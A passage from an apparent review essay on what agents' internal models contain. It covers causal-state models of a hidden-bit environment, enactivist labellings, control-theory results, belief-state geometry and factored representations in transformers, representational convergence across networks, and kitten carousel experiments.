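Baltieri and colleagues show how far the models can differ with an environment that contains one hidden bit, either 0 or 1. Action 0 resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and action 1 holds it as it is. After each action the agent gets a reading of the bit. Suppose 10% of the readings are wrong. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each further reading of 1 while the agent holds the bit multiplies the odds by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. A run of 1s therefore gives

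- 9 to 1, or 0.9
- 81 to 1, or 0.988
- 729 to 1, or 0.9986

and so on without end. If the belief is p, the probability that the next reading after a hold will be 1 is 0.1 + 0.8p. Every belief thus gives a different prediction, and the environment model needs infinitely many causal states.

Now suppose a controller resets the bit, holds it twice, and then resets it again. It gets at most three readings of the same bit, so the belief can take only seven values: 0.0014, 0.012, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.988 and 0.9986. The environment is no simpler than before, but this controller never holds the bit long enough for the belief to reach other values.

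The controller in Baltieri and colleagues' own example is a little more selective. After a reset it always holds once, and it holds a second time only if the reading after the first hold is 1. It can be in three modes, so the agent model has three causal states. The joint model has five:

- The controller is about to reset.
- It is about to hold for the first time, with a belief of 0.9.
- It is about to hold for the first time, with a belief of 0.1.
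- It is about to hold for the second time, with a belief of 0.988.
- It is about to hold for the second time, with a belief of 0.5.

The first of these states combines histories with very different beliefs. The belief is 0.9986 after three readings of 1 and 0.012 after two readings of 0. In both cases the controller is about to reset the bit, so its current value does not affect what happens next. A system trained to predict this process could therefore store the same internal state for both histories and still predict perfectly.

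The system would fail if someone replaced the controller with one that held the bit at that point. The next reading would then be 1 with a probability of 0.899 after the first history and 0.110 after the second, but the system would make the same prediction for both. A researcher who had found five distinct clusters in the system's activations would have correctly described what it learned, but would be wrong to conclude that the environment has only five states worth distinguishing. Recordings made with the old controller would not reveal the mistake.

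A trained network might keep the belief even when it doesn't need it, and it could then handle the new controller. The mathematics establishes only what a network can leave out without making worse predictions, so experiments are needed to find out what a trained network actually leaves out.

The practical difference between five states and infinitely many is also smaller than it sounds. After three readings of 1, the probability that the next reading will be 1 is 0.8989, and further readings cannot raise it above 0.9. An agent that stopped counting at three would usually predict almost as well as an ideal one. It would go badly wrong only after unusual sequences, such as ten readings of 1 followed by three of 0. An ideal observer would then still put the odds that the bit is 1 at almost 5 million to 1, while the agent that stopped counting would put them at even. If the bit is 1, three wrong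 readings in a row happen only one time in a thousand.

### Actions the agent never takes

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted version of the environment model that makes predictions only for "supported" actions, which are those the agent has some chance of taking after a given history. For these actions, it gives the same predictions as the original model. For any other action, it gives a failure symbol and moves to a "sink" state, where it gives that symbol forever.

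They prove that the joint model fully determines this restricted model. For a single step, a joint causal state fixes the probability of every combination of an action and an observation. Adding the probabilities of the combinations that contain a particular action gives the probability of that action. Dividing each combination's probability by this sum gives the probability of its observation given the action. For example, if the agent holds the bit with probability 0.2, and the combination "hold, then read 1" has probability 0.164, then the probability of reading 1 given a hold is 0.164/0.2 = 0.82. If the agent never holds, the divisor is zero and the model gives the failure symbol. The same reasoning applies after each supported step.

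The restricted model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint model. In the example it has six, the five joint states and the sink, whereas the unrestricted model of the same environment has infinitely many. The joint model does not determine the unrestricted one, because its five states contain no information about what would happen after a third hold. Complete models of the environment and the agent are enough to work out the joint process, provided that together they contain everything relevant to its future.

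Unlike the successor representation, the restricted model can distinguish a wall from a habit of not going right, because the record now includes actions as well as places. When the random robot tries to go right from the middle room, it hits the bricks and stays where it is, so the model predicts that going right will leave it in the middle room. Robot 1 never tries to go right from there, so the model gives the failure symbol.

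Even a little exploration changes the result. Suppose the controller holds 1% of the time when it would otherwise reset the bit. Runs of holds can then have any length, so the restricted model needs infinitely many states, as the unrestricted one does. The same is true at a rate of one in a million, although almost every record would look as it did before. A network trained on limited data would see very few long runs and might still learn something close to the five states. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which actions the data can support predictions about than to how many states a real network will store.

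### One corridor, two bodies

Because the environment model covers every sequence of actions, it does not depend on the agent's habits, but it does depend on which actions the agent's body allows. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, build a theory around this dependence. They take five enactivist principles as axioms and ask what mathematics would suit someone who accepted them. Two are by now familiar. They are that perception is a sensorimotor skill, and that the brain has no states with content, only tendencies that come from a history of interaction. The other three are that one cannot meaningfully understand the brain, the body and the environment in isolation from each other, that the properties that matter for cognition emerge from their interaction, and that agents differ in how well they are attuned to their surroundings.

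One approach models the agent and the environment each as a set of states with labelled transitions between them, where each label pairs a sensation with a motor command. The states of the coupled system are all pairs of an environment state and an agent state, and its transitions are those that both systems allow. For example, if the environment allows any command in a corner but the agent's current state allows only a move left, the coupled system contains only the move left from that pair of states.

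Suppose each state has a label, such as a sensor reading or a category that matters to the agent, like safe or dangerous. A labelling is "sufficient" if the current label and the next command always determine the next label. Splitting some labels into finer ones can make an insufficient labelling sufficient. Weinstein and colleagues prove that if each command has one definite result, there is exactly one way to do this with the fewest distinctions. The resulting labels resemble causal states, because they separate two situations only if some sequence of actions would eventually reveal the difference.

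Their main example is a corridor of five squares, numbered −2 to 2, in which the two end squares smell bad. One agent can step left or right, and the other can turn around or step forward. Both have the same sensor, which detects only the smell.

The first agent has to distinguish all five squares. The second can face either way on each square, which makes ten situations, but these also reduce to five labels. Its label is the number of the square if it faces right, and minus that number if it faces left. It gives the same label to facing right on square 1 and facing left on square −1, because in both cases a bad smell is one step ahead, but different labels to facing right and facing left on square 1.

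Both agents need five labels, but the labels are connected differently. For the first agent, they form a line, like the corridor. For the second, stepping forward moves along the labels from −2 to 2, and turning around switches between 2 and −2 or between 1 and −1. Drawing these connections as a graph and filling in its one triangle leaves a loop. The topology of an ideal internal structure can therefore depend on an agent's body even when its surroundings and sensor stay the same.

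This supports the enactive claim that a description of the surroundings alone does not determine what an agent should represent. It gives less support to the claim that brain, body and environment are inseparable, because Weinstein and colleagues specify the environment and the agent separately and then compute how they interact. They could not do this if neither made sense alone. They would point out that even their description of the environment has to mention the body's sensations and commands. A representationalist can accept this and say that researchers also need to know about the body.

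The example also gives the first agent something like a built-in compass, because its command "left" always means the same direction in the corridor. The second agent cannot tell the two ends apart, because the corridor looks the same from either direction. Part of the difference between the two structures therefore comes from what the agents can find out, rather than from how they move.

The proof of uniqueness also does not extend to the weaker requirement that the last two labels and commands, rather than just the last one, determine what comes next. Weinstein and colleagues give an example with two separate chains of three states, 0 → 1 → 2 and 3 → 4 → 5, where 2 and 5 have their own labels and the other four states share one. Splitting the shared label into {0, 1} and {3, 4} meets this requirement, and so does splitting it into {0, 4} and {1, 3}. Neither split makes more distinctions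 than it needs. Two agents with a short memory could therefore be equally well adapted to the same environment and still group its states differently, so a mismatch between their representations would not show that either had learned the wrong thing.

To show that an agent could find such a structure through interaction, Weinstein and colleagues simulated a mouse in a branching maze with 15 positions. At first its only labels were "cheese" and "no cheese". The mouse chose left or right at random. Whenever the same label and turn led to different results, an algorithm split the label in two at random. It also merged labels that proved interchangeable. Over 20 runs, the algorithm found the smallest sufficient set of labels after 364 steps on average.

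The mouse had to move for this to work, but it did not have to decide where to go, since its turns were random. When the algorithm split a label, it reassigned positions in the maze to the new labels, which a real mouse could not do because it could not observe its position. This amounts to redesigning the mouse's sensor during the experiment. Weinstein and colleagues have no proof that the method always finds the smallest set, and they expect that it might fail on harder problems.

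### What a good controller must contain

Two older results from cybernetics and control theory seem to show that anything that controls its environment well must contain a model of it. The first is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970. They consider a regulator that responds to a system's state and is meant to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Since its responses are a function of the system's states, they call the regulator a model of the system.

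The theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. A greenhouse controller that opens a vent above 25 °C and closes it below that temperature could qualify because it gives one response to each temperature, even though it need not predict anything or store how the greenhouse warms up. If one response were best in every state, a regulator that always gave that response would also count as a model. In the terms of control theory and reinforcement learning, the theorem shows that the regulator has a deterministic policy, but not that it has a world model or would cope with a new goal. Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because they assume the agent is competent at many multi-step goals.

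The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, is more specific about what is inside the controller. Suppose a car's cruise control adds 100 newtons of force for every km/h the car is below its target speed. On a steady slope that pulls the car back with 500 newtons, the car settles at 5 km/h below its target, because the controller adds force only when there is an error. A better controller adds up the error over time and sets the force in proportion to the total. The total grows until the force reaches 500 newtons and the error is zero, and then stays constant.

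Like the pull of the slope, the stored total stays the same unless something changes it. To cancel a pull that rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a part that could oscillate at the same frequency. According to the principle, any controller that uses feedback to remove such an error completely, even when the car's properties vary slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

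The copy covers only how the disturbance changes over time. It contains no map of the road, and a total corresponding to 500 newtons could be due to a slope, a headwind or a dragging brake. The principle also does not apply to a controller that keeps the error small without eliminating it, and it does not explain how a system acquires the right internal part.

One can predict from the controller's internal structure how it will generalise, as long as one also knows how the car responds to force. If the system is stable, a controller that adds up its errors will correct for any steady pull within the engine's power, including on slopes it has never encountered. On a road that keeps rising and falling, an error will generally persist.

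## Structure measured inside trained networks

A system that predicts a joint process can treat two histories as the same if the difference between them will never matter to this agent in this environment. Researchers test which distinctions trained networks keep by training transformers on small artificial processes for which they can calculate an ideal observer's beliefs. Other researchers compare how different networks represent the same inputs. If networks with different designs and training data arrange the inputs similarly, the arrangement probably depends more on what the data describe than on any one network.

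### Belief states as a shape

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from processes with hidden states. For each symbol x, such a process has a table T⁽ˣ⁾. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If η lists an observer's current probabilities for the hidden states, then seeing x changes them to

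η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾ · 1)

The numerator gives a weight for each state. The denominator is the sum of these weights, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1) forever. If an observer starts at an unknown point in this cycle and sees 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance in the second. The two belief states are therefore different even though they give the same prediction for the next digit.

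The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each symbol moves every point into a smaller, distorted triangle nearer one corner. Repeating this with different symbols gives triangles within triangles, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

The transformer received only the symbols. After training, Shai and colleagues recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find a plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. This shows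 that the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

A second process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. This match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. The last layer had merged some of the states, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next prediction.

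This result is more surprising than it may seem, because a transformer can look back at every earlier symbol at each step. It could compute each prediction separately, without ever representing information that the current prediction does not need. But all the differences it kept help predict later symbols from the same process, so the fractal is not evidence that a network would keep information that would matter only if someone replaced the agent, as in the hidden bit example.

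The shape is in the activations, but Shai and colleagues found it by calculating the beliefs from the known process and then looking for them. Nobody can do the same calculation for text or recordings of an animal, because the hidden states are unknown.

### Separate beliefs for separate parts

A hidden process can have several parts, such as two devices with three possible states each. A table of probabilities for every combination of states has nine entries, which must add up to 1, so it contains eight free numbers. A separate list for each device contains two free numbers, for a total of four. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the probability of each combination only if the beliefs about the devices are independent. For example, if two switches are always in the same position, each might have a 50% chance of being on, but those two probabilities don't show that the switches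 match.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 arbitrary symbols, so the symbols did not reveal that they had five parts. A joint belief would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would need 5 × 2 = 10 in total.

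At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. By the end, 11 did. By the same measure, the ideal separate beliefs would take 10 dimensions and the ideal joint beliefs 135. The network in the main experiment had a residual stream of 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint representation. Networks with 480 dimensions had enough room for it and still learned the smaller one, so lack of room does not explain the result.

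The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, holding the others fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations changed. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, and the combined variation occupied 12 dimensions, so there was little overlap. The network's initial embeddings of individual symbols already separated the five outputs.

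They then replaced some of the symbols at random, which made separate beliefs about the five processes inaccurate. The observer cannot tell whether a symbol is genuine and informative about all five processes or random and informative about none, so its beliefs about them become linked, as with the matching switches. Even so, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the networks later used more dimensions and predicted better, but when it affected 20% of the symbols, they stayed close to the smaller representation.

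Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards dividing the world into parts. The experiment supports this for processes made of parts with an occasional random symbol, but it doesn't show whether networks also divide up processes that have no parts. The bias may also depend on the architecture. Small recurrent networks gave similar results, but in larger ones the variation spread over more dimensions.

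The result is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof, because a network's bias may happen to suit a particular kind of world. In this experiment the researchers also built the parts themselves, so they knew which division to look for.

### Watching two agents

Ehrlich and colleagues added feedback between the hidden processes, which the experiments above lacked. In their main experiment, one agent has three hidden states and the other has two. At each step the first agent emits a symbol that affects how the second behaves, and the second agent's reply affects the first. The transformer has to predict each pair of symbols in a sequence of eight pairs from the pairs before it.

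Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the two beliefs remain separable even with feedback, provided that they start out independent and the observer sees both agents' symbols. The observer then knows what each agent received and how it replied, and can update its belief about each from that record alone. The belief about the second agent must also include its latest symbol, which the first agent has not yet answered.

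Linear probes recovered these beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, but this is less impressive than it sounds because probes of untrained networks already reached at least 0.83 in a version with the agents' roles swapped. The sequences are short, and an untrained network preserves much of the information about recent symbols, so a probe can partly reconstruct the beliefs from it. However, training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280, and probes for beliefs from shuffled sequences recovered almost nothing.

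To test whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues changed its activations so that its belief about one agent came from a different sequence while its belief about the other stayed the same. They then compared its prediction with an ideal observer's prediction from the new combination. On a scale where 0% means an edit had no effect and 100% means it worked perfectly, these edits scored about 98%. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions that also matched the ideal ones.

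Ehrlich and colleagues made these edits after the last layer, where almost all that remains is to turn the activations into a prediction. The edits therefore show that the network bases its predictions on the beliefs, but not that earlier layers use one belief to compute the next. The method also failed in some cases, and they do not know why. In two loops containing a different kind of agent, the scores ranged from 90% down to −41%, where the negative score means that the edit moved the prediction further from the target.

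Ehrlich and colleagues also found that probes sometimes read a belief along directions that had little effect on the output, relying on small variations that tracked the belief. The edits worked only when they fitted a map that predicted activations from beliefs, rather than the reverse.

Keeping a separate belief about each agent saves more dimensions as the number of agents grows. In a simulated game of telephone, each agent passes a symbol to the next agent in a ring. Each agent has three hidden states and three possible latest symbols, so a belief about one agent covers nine combinations and has eight free probabilities. Separate beliefs about N agents therefore need 8N dimensions, while a joint belief needs 9ᴺ − 1. For three agents, that is 24 dimensions compared with 728, and for five, 40 compared with 59,048.

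These are upper limits, since the beliefs that actually occur may not vary much in every dimension. Capturing 95% of the variation in the ideal joint beliefs took 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. The networks' dimension counts were always within one of the much smaller number for separate beliefs.

### Hiding one side of the exchange

The separation depends on seeing what both agents do. Suppose a cat is either hungry or full, and its owner moves the food bowl whenever it miaows. An observer who hears the miaows can keep separate beliefs about the cat's hunger and the bowl's position. An observer who can't hear them might know only that either the cat is hungry and the bowl has moved, or the cat is full and the bowl hasn't moved. Separate probabilities for hunger and position would then lose the link between them.

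Ehrlich and colleagues measured this effect with two agents that each had five hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs took 8 dimensions by the 95% measure when it saw both agents' symbols, and about 22 when either agent's symbols were missing. An observer that receives less information can thus need a more complicated representation.

Trained networks showed the same effect less clearly. They used 16 dimensions on average when both agents' symbols were visible, and 28 or 27 when one agent's were missing. Ehrlich and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of the process. In all ten comparisons, the network with less information used more dimensions, though in one case the difference was only two. The effect disappeared when the researchers counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variation instead of 95%. The networks also used more dimensions than they needed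 to represent the ideal beliefs, so some of the counted dimensions probably did not represent beliefs.

This supports part of the case for interaction. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues showed that a record of actions can identify which of several worlds produced a set of images. Ehrlich and colleagues show that it can also simplify the structure a predictor needs. But the network never takes an action in either condition, so the benefit comes from seeing actions in the data. The networks that saw only one side predicted their own data almost as well as possible, so they did learn, but the structure they learned was more complicated.

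### What separate beliefs do and do not imply

The proof that any joint sequence could come from a feedback loop shows why separate beliefs need not mean there were two agents. It splits the probability of each pair of symbols into the probability of the first given the past, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first and the past. Each factor then defines an agent. The same split works for the odd and even letters of a novel written by one author.

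A division that saves many dimensions is better evidence of real parts, since an arbitrary division might require each "agent" to have an enormous memory. The odd-numbered letters of a novel, for instance, are hard to predict without understanding the whole story. But Ehrlich and colleagues point out that the same process may have several compact divisions, and they do not know which one a transformer would favour. Their mathematical definition of an agent also covers anything that has a memory and produces outputs in response to inputs, even a vending machine, so the parts need not be agents in any richer sense.

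Separate beliefs could still help a network generalise. Suppose someone replaces the second agent with one with a different policy. An ideal observer could keep using its rule for updating its belief about the first agent, because that rule uses only the symbols the first agent received and sent. The observer's belief about the second agent would be wrong until it learned how the new one behaves. An observer that had learned only the minimal structure of the original joint process would have no separate rule for the first agent that it could keep using.

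It is an open question whether a trained transformer has this advantage. Ehrlich and colleagues tested their networks on new sequences from the same loops that produced the training data. A network might separate the two beliefs but still update one of them using a shortcut that works only for the original partner. Researchers could test for this by replacing one agent and checking whether the network's belief about the other remains accurate.

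### Comparing different networks

Outside such artificial processes, researchers rarely know what an ideal observer would believe, but they can still compare networks with one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. The paper proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it likens to Plato's ideal forms.

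Researchers compare networks by the relations each one represents among inputs, because one network might have 1,000 dimensions and another 4,000, with no correspondence between them. A common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour similarity. To calculate it, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model their captions, find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model, and average the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. If the three nearest neighbours of a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one model and a wolf, a cat and a horse in the other, the score for the dog is 2/3. With 1,024 items and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

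Another measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the similarities among all pairs of inputs, near and far. CKA uses more information than a list of neighbours, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that it can rise with a network's size even when the networks have nothing in common. There are two reasons for this:

- When a network has many dimensions and the researcher uses few inputs, some patterns in the activations match by chance. The expected chance score grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs.
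- Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and found the best match among the layers after each shuffle. They used the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold, then rescaled the scores so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, if the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

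Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The corrected CKA scores still correlate with capability, however, and they present their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than a disproof.

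The correction removes chance agreement, which Landau and Keren had worried might explain some of the apparent convergence, but it does not solve the disjunction problem.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The results could therefore differ because of the scale each measure captures or because of its sensitivity to exact distances.

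To separate the two, they use a global measure that ignores exact distances. As they raise a distance threshold, items link into connected pieces, and each time two pieces merge, they record the pair of items that joined them. For n items this gives n − 1 pairs, which form a tree connecting all the items. The score is the share of pairs that two networks' trees have in common.

For example, if four items lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, the tree joins each item to the next. If another network puts them at 0, 1, 4 and 20, the distances are different but the tree is the same. The tree shows which items joined, which a Betti number would not.

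After the same correction for chance, the trees of vision and language models still agreed, and the agreement was generally stronger in more capable models. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to global structure. But their tree is less global than it may sound, and partly repeats the old measure. If no two distances are equal, the tree must join every item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of it.

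They also tested how much agreement about distance remains, by giving each shared pair a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances between the two items in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. As τ decreased, the scores fell and capable models lost their advantage, for both the neighbours and the trees.

How to interpret this depends on how strict the setting is. If two networks differ by 10% on a distance, the pair has a weight of 0.91 at the most tolerant setting shown (τ = 1), but less than 0.0001 at the middle setting (τ = 0.01). Very few pairs could pass such a strict test, so it would be surprising if the trend persisted. The results show that networks do not converge on exact distances, but their distances might still be roughly similar.

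### Shared attributes as an explanation

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why networks can agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them. In their model, each item has a few attributes from a long list, and each attribute has its own direction in activation space. A network represents an item as the sum of its attributes' directions, each multiplied by a strength, plus noise. An item has the same attributes in every network, but the directions, strengths and noise vary between networks.

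Suppose a dog and a cat share three attributes (animal, furry and pet), but the dog barks and the cat miaows. A car has none of these attributes. If a network represents the attributes as perpendicular directions with equal strengths, the cosine similarity between dog and cat is 3/4. If another network represents "pet" twice as strongly as the other attributes, the similarity is 6/7. In both networks, the similarity between dog and car is 0. The similarity between dog and cat therefore depends on the network, but in both a cat is closer to a dog than a car is.

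Bangachev and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The rewritten activations often matched better between vision and language models than the originals. Subtracting each model's average activation and putting all activations on the same scale also consistently improved the match, as expected if some of the differences came from the models rather than the items.

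Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how errors usually shrink as a sample grows. A word 100 times more common would have about a tenth of the disagreement.

This account gives a different reason why wider networks score higher on CKA. A larger space has more room to keep the attributes' directions nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less. Bangachev and colleagues found that directions overlapped less in larger models. If they are right, width raises the score partly by improving the representation. But Gröger and colleagues showed with random data that width can also raise the score without improving the representation, so both effects may be present.

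If the attributes are features of the world, this agreement is good evidence that representations can be studied without studying the learner's actions. The networks in these comparisons learned from pictures and text, and most never controlled what they received. But people decided what to photograph and write about. A common word has less noise because people use it often, so the agreement depends partly on human interests. Two networks could converge both because they learned about the same world and because the same kind of agent selected their data.

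### World models with different encoders

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, extended the test to networks that predict the effects of actions. In each of their world models, a fixed encoder turns an image into a set of features, and a six-layer transformer learns to predict the next features from recent features and actions. The models learned five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze and manipulating a rope.

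Li and colleagues varied the encoder to test whether the predictors would become alike even though they received different features. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers that had learned from images in different ways, while ResNet is an older kind of network that uses convolution, applying the same small filters all over an image. They used the predictor with the small version of DINOv2 as a reference, because it planned best overall, and measured how many nearest neighbours the other predictors shared with it.

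Predictors with SigLIP and MAE encoders generally became more like the reference over ten rounds of training. Similarity between the encoders does not fully explain this, because after the first round the predictors usually agreed less than their encoders did, and their agreement then often rose. In some tasks, the predictors became more like one another while becoming less like their own encoders. But with longer training, agreement sometimes rose, fell or levelled off, so the trend may not continue.

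The predictor with a ResNet encoder stayed unlike the others, which Li and colleagues attribute to its architecture. It was also much worse at planning in some tasks, with a success rate of 26% at pushing an object, compared with 90% for the reference. Poor performance could contribute to the difference if only capable models converge, but it does not seem to explain all of it. In the maze, the ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models, and was still the least similar to the reference.

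### Stitching two networks together

Two networks can have the same neighbours and still store information in forms that the other cannot use. Model stitching tests this directly. Li and colleagues took the first three layers of one predictor and the last three of another, and trained small adapter networks to translate between them. Everything else stayed fixed. They then used the combined model to plan actions in the maze and in a harder task called Wall, with these success rates:

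| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The maze results suggest that the predictors contain much of the same usable information. The adapters may have contributed to these results by learning to rearrange their inputs, but they could not supply information that the first three layers had lost.

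In Wall, even the best combination did clearly worse than the original DINOv2 and SigLIP models, which succeeded about 90% of the time. The combinations that began with MAE almost always failed. Li and colleagues suggest that the MAE model lacked information needed for planning. But on its own it succeeded in more than half its attempts, so its first three layers must have passed useful information to its last three. It seems at least as likely that the adapters could not translate this information.

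Li and colleagues also report a "retention" score, which divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the original models' rates. Dividing by the product makes stitching look better than it is. If two models each succeeded half the time and their combination succeeded a quarter of the time, the retention score would be 1, although the combination succeeded only half as often as either model.

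### Different eyes, the same body

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the predictors for a given task differed in how they observed the environment. They all learned about the same environment and received the same kind of actions, and the researchers compared them on the same recorded journeys. The comparisons between vision and language models did not vary a policy or a body either, because the models were not controlling one. The results therefore bear on whether structure depends on architecture and type of data, but they do not test the enactive claim that it depends on how an agent acts.

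Varying the policy could well change the result. The middle room's nearest neighbour in the successor representation differs between the two robots that each avoid one door, so a nearest-neighbour measure with k = 1 would show no agreement for that room. But if a network is trained to predict the result of each action, on data that includes every action in every room, there is no such reason for its arrangement of the rooms to differ between the two robots.

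One could therefore train several predictors with the same encoder on journeys from different policies, and compare them on the same images. If the images' neighbours still agreed across predictors, that would be better evidence than agreement across encoders that the structure belongs to the environment. Changing the agent's body would be a harder test, because even two perfect predictors could differ if their agents need differently connected internal states, as the two agents in the corridor with smelly ends do.

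## Experiments on how animals and simulated agents learn space

Nobody varied how an agent moved in the comparisons between trained networks. Researchers who study the perception of space can do so by carrying an animal along a path instead of letting it walk, then testing what it has learned or recording its neural activity. Enactivists cite experiments in this field in which animals did not learn to see properly because they did not move themselves, while representationalists cite findings that spatial structure in the brain persists while an animal sleeps.

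### Two kittens on a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known of these experiments in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and a mechanism moved the other by the same amount, so both received much the same visual motion, but only the walking kitten produced it.

Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at an approaching object, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff. A visual cliff is a sheet of glass with a floor just under one half and a much lower floor under the other, so one side looks like a drop. The kittens that had walked behaved normally. The kittens that had ridden failed the tests and did not distinguish the two sides of the cliff.

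Held proposed that an animal learns to guide its movements by sight from the regular way its own motor commands change what it sees. The walking kitten experienced this regularity, whereas the carried kitten's view changed regardless of what it did. The experiment therefore varied two things together, because the carried kitten neither controlled its path nor had access to the commands that produced the motion it saw. Lampinen and colleagues could separate these two factors in artificial agents by training them on an expert's recorded actions, but experimenters cannot give a kitten its partner's motor commands.

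In 1970, Hein, Held and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens could see well and had just become reluctant to move. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other. A general reluctance to move would have affected both eyes.

In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues proposed instead that carried kittens learn little because they pay little attention. They had some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. The kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart without walking, while kittens that had similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. Attention could also explain the experiment with one eye at a time,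 if a kitten pays less attention while someone carries it.

An enactivist can reasonably reply that paying attention is an action, since a kitten turns its head and eyes to follow a toy car. But this replaces the claim that an animal must walk to learn depth with the much weaker claim that it must look around. Other skills may still need more specific practice. In another of Hein's experiments, kittens that had never seen their own paws stretched them towards a surface but could not aim them accurately.

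The evidence from adult humans is similarly mixed. Held and Hein asked people to mark the corners of a square while looking through a prism that shifted everything sideways. People learned to compensate if they moved their own hand, but not if an experimenter moved it or if it stayed still. In related experiments, people adapted when they walked wearing prisms but not when they travelled in a wheelchair, even if they steered it. So controlling where they went was not enough for these people, although it seems to have helped the kittens in go-carts.

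However, several later studies found that people adapted equally well to passive movement, and a few found that they adapted with no movement at all. Some researchers suggested that people adapt because they see their hand in one place and feel it in another. This mismatch is the same whether they move the hand or someone else does. Together, the experiments show that self-movement often helps an animal or a person learn, but not that it is necessary.

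### A torus in the activity of grid cells

The kitten experiments measured behaviour and did not show what had changed in the kittens' brains. Recordings from rats' brains can show the internal structure directly. A grid cell fires when the rat is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, and the lattices of cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

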